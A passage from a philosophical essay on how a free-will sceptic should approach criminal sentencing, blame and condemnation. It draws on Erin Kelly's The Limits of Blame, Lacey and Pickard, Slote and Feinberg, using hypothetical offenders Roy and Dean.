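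A judge who is sceptical about free will would also have to be stricter than many judges are about when good character can reduce a sentence. A judge who believes in desert may take a year off a fraudster's sentence because he has raised money for a hospice. A sceptic can do so only if the fundraising makes him less likely to commit fraud again, or if the hospice would suffer without him.

Roy's release is harder to accept. If he could still pay someone else to burn his lodgers, he would still be dangerous, and the case would be different. If he can't, the lodgers have to watch him go home, and the court can only tell him its judgment of his character.

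### Kelly on guilt and character

Kelly argues in *The Limits of Blame* (2018) that courts should not blame people at all, and she restates her reasons in an article, *Is blame warranted in applying justice?* (2021). A judgment that someone acted wrongly is about an act. Blame adds a negative evaluation of the person's character or will, and a response that the blamer thinks the person deserves. The legal test of guilt can't support blame, because it requires a voluntary act and usually a mental state such as intention, recklessness or negligence, and these show only that the defendant was minimally rational.

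Her clearest example is Sharon Patterson, who was looking after a two-year-old boy. She stopped giving him water in the evenings because he wet the bed, and later restricted it during the day to get him to eat. The boy died. Patterson has an intellectual disability and thought she was helping him. A Connecticut court accepted that she had not understood the danger, but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide because a reasonable person would have understood it. She got ten years in prison. Because she was convicted for failing to meet that standard, it would be a mistake to conclude from the verdict that she was callous.

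Kelly thinks courts should not try to fix this by looking more closely at each defendant's mind and history, because people reasonably disagree about how much a hard life excuses, and such judgments are too subtle to write into rules. She wants the state to use sanctions only to protect people's rights, and to condemn acts without condemning the people who commit them. She also thinks sanctions should be heavier for more wrongful types of crime, even where a heavy sanction for a minor crime would be a good deterrent.

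This could give Dean a limit on his detention that doesn't depend on predictions, which he lacked under the quarantine model. A sceptic who thinks acts can still be wrong could adopt Kelly's ranking of crimes, and one who doesn't could rank them by how much harm they do. Either would have to accept that the state will sometimes release someone who is still dangerous.

Kelly is not a hard incompatibilist. In *Erin Kelly's The Limits of Blame*, Alexandre Abitbol (2019) notes that Kelly implicitly rejects the arguments of Galen Strawson and Pereboom, since she thinks people may deserve blame if they could have acted well. This exposes her to an objection in the first review of her book. Nobody should go to prison for a pure accident, so the court must ask whether the defendant had a guilty mind. But if it punishes only culpable people, why should it not blame them?

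The first half of the objection is weak. A court can find out whether a driver saw the pedestrian without deciding whether he is cruel, and it needs to find out because a driver who aimed at her is more dangerous than one who skidded. The second half is a difficulty for Kelly. Her best answer is that blame is optional, so a state that must justify itself to everyone should not impose it. A hard incompatibilist can say that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense.

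Abitbol's own objection concerns hardship. Kelly thinks hardship makes it less reasonable to expect someone to act well, and so interferes with the inference from a bad act to a bad character. Abitbol applies this to Brock Turner, the Stanford swimmer convicted of sexual assault. Turner's comfortable life arguably gave him a sense of entitlement, and he was drunk. If these count as obstacles to acting well, Kelly should withhold blame from him, which Abitbol thinks absurd. In another review, *The Limits Of Blame* (2019), Leora Dahan Katz similarly argues that being particularly arrogant could be an excuse on Kelly's theory.

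Turner's case is easier for hard incompatibilists than for Kelly. They agree that he does not basically deserve to suffer, but they deny that his upbringing undermines inferences about his character. A sense of entitlement is a vice, wherever it came from, and it helps explain what he did.

A sceptic can agree with Kelly that courts should keep verdicts on character out of the trial. Jurors may misread the evidence if they hear too much about the defendant's faults. In *Moral Character, Motive, and the Psychology of Blame*, Nadler and McDonnell (2011) studied how laypeople assign blame. According to the legal review site Jotwell, they concluded that negative information about a person's character influences how people interpret the act. If so, a jury that knows Roy is cruel may be too quick to believe that he started a fire on purpose.

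### Responsibility without blame in the courtroom

A court could also regard offenders as blameworthy without hostility. Lacey and Pickard (2012), in *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room?*, take this approach from the treatment of personality disorders and addictions, whose symptoms may be crimes. They cite a finding that 64 per cent of male and 50 per cent of female offenders have a personality disorder.

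A clinician who wants a patient to stop hurting people has to treat him as able to stop. She asks him to explain himself, and his therapy group may suspend him if he lapses, but staff try to do this with concern and without anger or contempt. In the terms introduced earlier, they keep detached blame and avoid affective blame.

Lacey and Pickard would leave the grounds for conviction as they are and change what happens afterwards. A court would impose serious consequences on Dean because he is blameworthy, and in proportion to how blameworthy he is, but it would not try to shame him. It would follow guidelines on how to speak to him and hear about the violent home he grew up in. Prisons would stop practices that degrade people, such as calling prisoners by numbers.

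Much of this would suit a sceptic, but Lacey and Pickard keep a kind of responsibility that hard incompatibilists may not grant. They count a person as responsible if he knows what he is doing and has enough choice and control over it. A sceptic can accept this if it means only that reasons and warnings can affect what he does, but she cannot agree that his blameworthiness justifies the consequences or settles how severe they should be. Lacey and Pickard do not commit themselves to that claim either. They want to show that even people who accept it need not be harsh.

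Roy's fall did not make him less blameworthy for burning his lodgers, so on their model a court would still have a reason to impose something serious on him. On the sceptic's view, the court would have that reason only if doing so did some good, such as paying for the lodgers' treatment out of his savings.

Gardner complains that Lacey and Pickard are sceptical about reproach, not blame, because they object to the effect of expressing blame. He also observes that they end up defending punishment. Both points seem right. If Roy deserves blame but expressing it would make him worse, a judge has a reason to keep quiet, but no reason to think that Roy deserves better. The evidence about effects is thin. Lacey and Pickard cite research suggesting that compassion helps patients, but know of none showing that a blaming attitude harms them.

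### Slote's just society

When Slote gave up his scepticism about responsibility, he argued that the idea of a good society can replace free will as the foundation for punishments and rewards, without relying on clinical treatment. On his view, a just society's laws can have legitimate authority over its members whether or not they have free will. Slote understood justice in terms of the attitudes and motives that it requires of citizens, so a judge could ask whether the law came from decent motives without deciding whether Dean was free. Slote thought that this would also help with offenders who have a genetic predisposition to crime, so proof that Dean had inherited his temper would not exempt him from the law.

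A hard incompatibilist can accept that just laws have authority, and that Dean is liable to a penalty under them in the way a driver is liable to a parking fine. But the authority to make laws does not justify every penalty legislators might attach to them. Legislators with decent motives who believed that nobody basically deserves to suffer would have no reason to hurt Roy when it would do no good. Slote's argument therefore supports the state's right to impose penalties that do some good, but it does not support retributivism.

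It also depends on the society being just. Kelly argues that it is unfair to punish people for breaking the rules of a shared scheme when they have never had a fair share of its benefits, even if what they did was wrong. Her main example is the poor, segregated Black neighbourhoods that government housing policy helped to create in American cities. Dean, who has had no settled home since he was 17, might make the same complaint. A court could answer that strangers outside pubs still have a right not to be beaten unconscious. That would justify restraining him, but the judge could not honestly tell him that he had betrayed a society that had treated him well.

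### Condemnation without hard treatment

Roy's lodgers may feel that a court that sends him home has treated their injuries as unimportant. Joel Feinberg's essay *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) suggests another option. Feinberg distinguished two parts of punishment, hard treatment and condemnation. A parking fine is unpleasant but condemns nobody, so he called it a mere penalty. A prison sentence for assault also expresses the community's resentment and disapproval. He thought the two parts could in principle be separated, and imagined a solemn public ritual, with music and drama, that condemned a criminal without imposing any further hardship.

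Feinberg described several things that condemnation achieves. If a pilot attacks a foreign ship without orders, his government can punish him to show that it does not stand behind the attack. A state that lets a type of killing go unpunished seems to accept it, as Texas did when its law allowed a husband to kill his wife's lover. Even if Roy deserves nothing, a court that condemned what he did could likewise assure the lodgers that the state is on their side and remind other landlords that their tenants have rights.

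A sceptic cannot have the court express resentment, as it does in Feinberg's account of condemnation, if resentment includes a belief in basic desert. But the judge can still tell Roy that burning people for fun was cruel and that nobody had to put up with it. The limits on Ruth's protest to Colin apply here too, so the judge may condemn only what Roy did and should say no more than the lodgers and the public need to hear. An elaborate shaming ritual would be hard to justify.

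The more serious doubt is whether words alone would be enough. People usually judge how seriously a court views a crime by the length of the sentence, and they may take condemnation without a sentence as a sign of indifference. Feinberg thought that hard treatment expresses condemnation by convention. Conventions can change, but a sceptic cannot change this one by herself. If condemnation impressed people only because they believed the criminal deserved to suffer, her court would be relying on a belief she thinks is false.

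Restorative justice, in which victims and offenders often meet, gives her some encouragement. Lacey and Pickard (2015), in *To Blame or to Forgive?*, cite studies in which offenders found hearing directly from the victim about the damage one of the most meaningful parts of the process. This suggests that words can matter to the person who did the harm, but it doesn't show whether words alone would satisfy Roy's lodgers.

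### Calling someone a bad person

The judge could go further and tell Roy that he is a bad man. Kelly would limit the judgment to the act. It is hard to separate the two completely, because calling the burning cruel already describes Roy's attitude when he did it. But a judge has good evidence of that attitude and much less about the rest of Roy's life.

Lacey and Pickard think that trials easily end up condemning the whole person, and that this makes it harder for him to change. They rely on the criminologist Shadd Maruna, who found that persistent offenders who had given up crime tended to describe themselves as basically good, led astray by outside forces, and now in control of their lives. Someone who accepts that he is bad to the core cannot tell this story. The evidence is limited, since people may tell the story because they have already stopped offending. A free will sceptic might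 also doubt that everyone has a good self underneath. But she can offer a similar story, because she also explains a person's past by causes outside his control and asks him to do better from now on.

Labelling offenders as bad may also lengthen their sentences. Kelly thinks that blame makes excessive punishment seem normal and reduces sympathy for prisoners, though she does not regard it as the main cause of mass imprisonment in the United States. Dahan Katz replies that Kelly has no empirical evidence for these effects, and that talk of danger may do as much harm as talk of blame. People who want to lock criminals up for good often say that criminals are too dangerous to live among us.

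This reply threatens the quarantine model more than Kelly's view, because the model makes danger the test. Denying free will may not remove the stigma either. Wasserman (2012) suggests that evidence of a genetic influence on violence may lead people to hold a man less responsible but also to see him as essentially aggressive. Evidence about his childhood might have the same effect. Someone who learns that Dean's violent home made him violent may excuse him but also give up on him.

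The sceptic can answer that "essentially" is a mistake, because Dean's callousness is an accidental property, which he might have lacked and may yet lose. She can also ask courts to make narrow findings. Recording that Dean has attacked three strangers while drunk, and thinks they asked for it, is more useful than recording that he is a thug, because it helps the court predict what he will do and gives him something definite to change.

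She also has a reason to remove penalties that outlast the sentence. Kelly notes that many American states deny former felons certification in trades such as plumbing and car repair. A court that judges only danger might bar a child abuser from nursery work, but it would have no reason to bar most thieves from plumbing.

Officials would still have to judge Dean's character under the quarantine model. They would have to keep asking what he is like for as long as they held him, and he would soon learn which answers they wanted to hear. Under a fixed sentence, he could go home without anyone having to find out what he is like.
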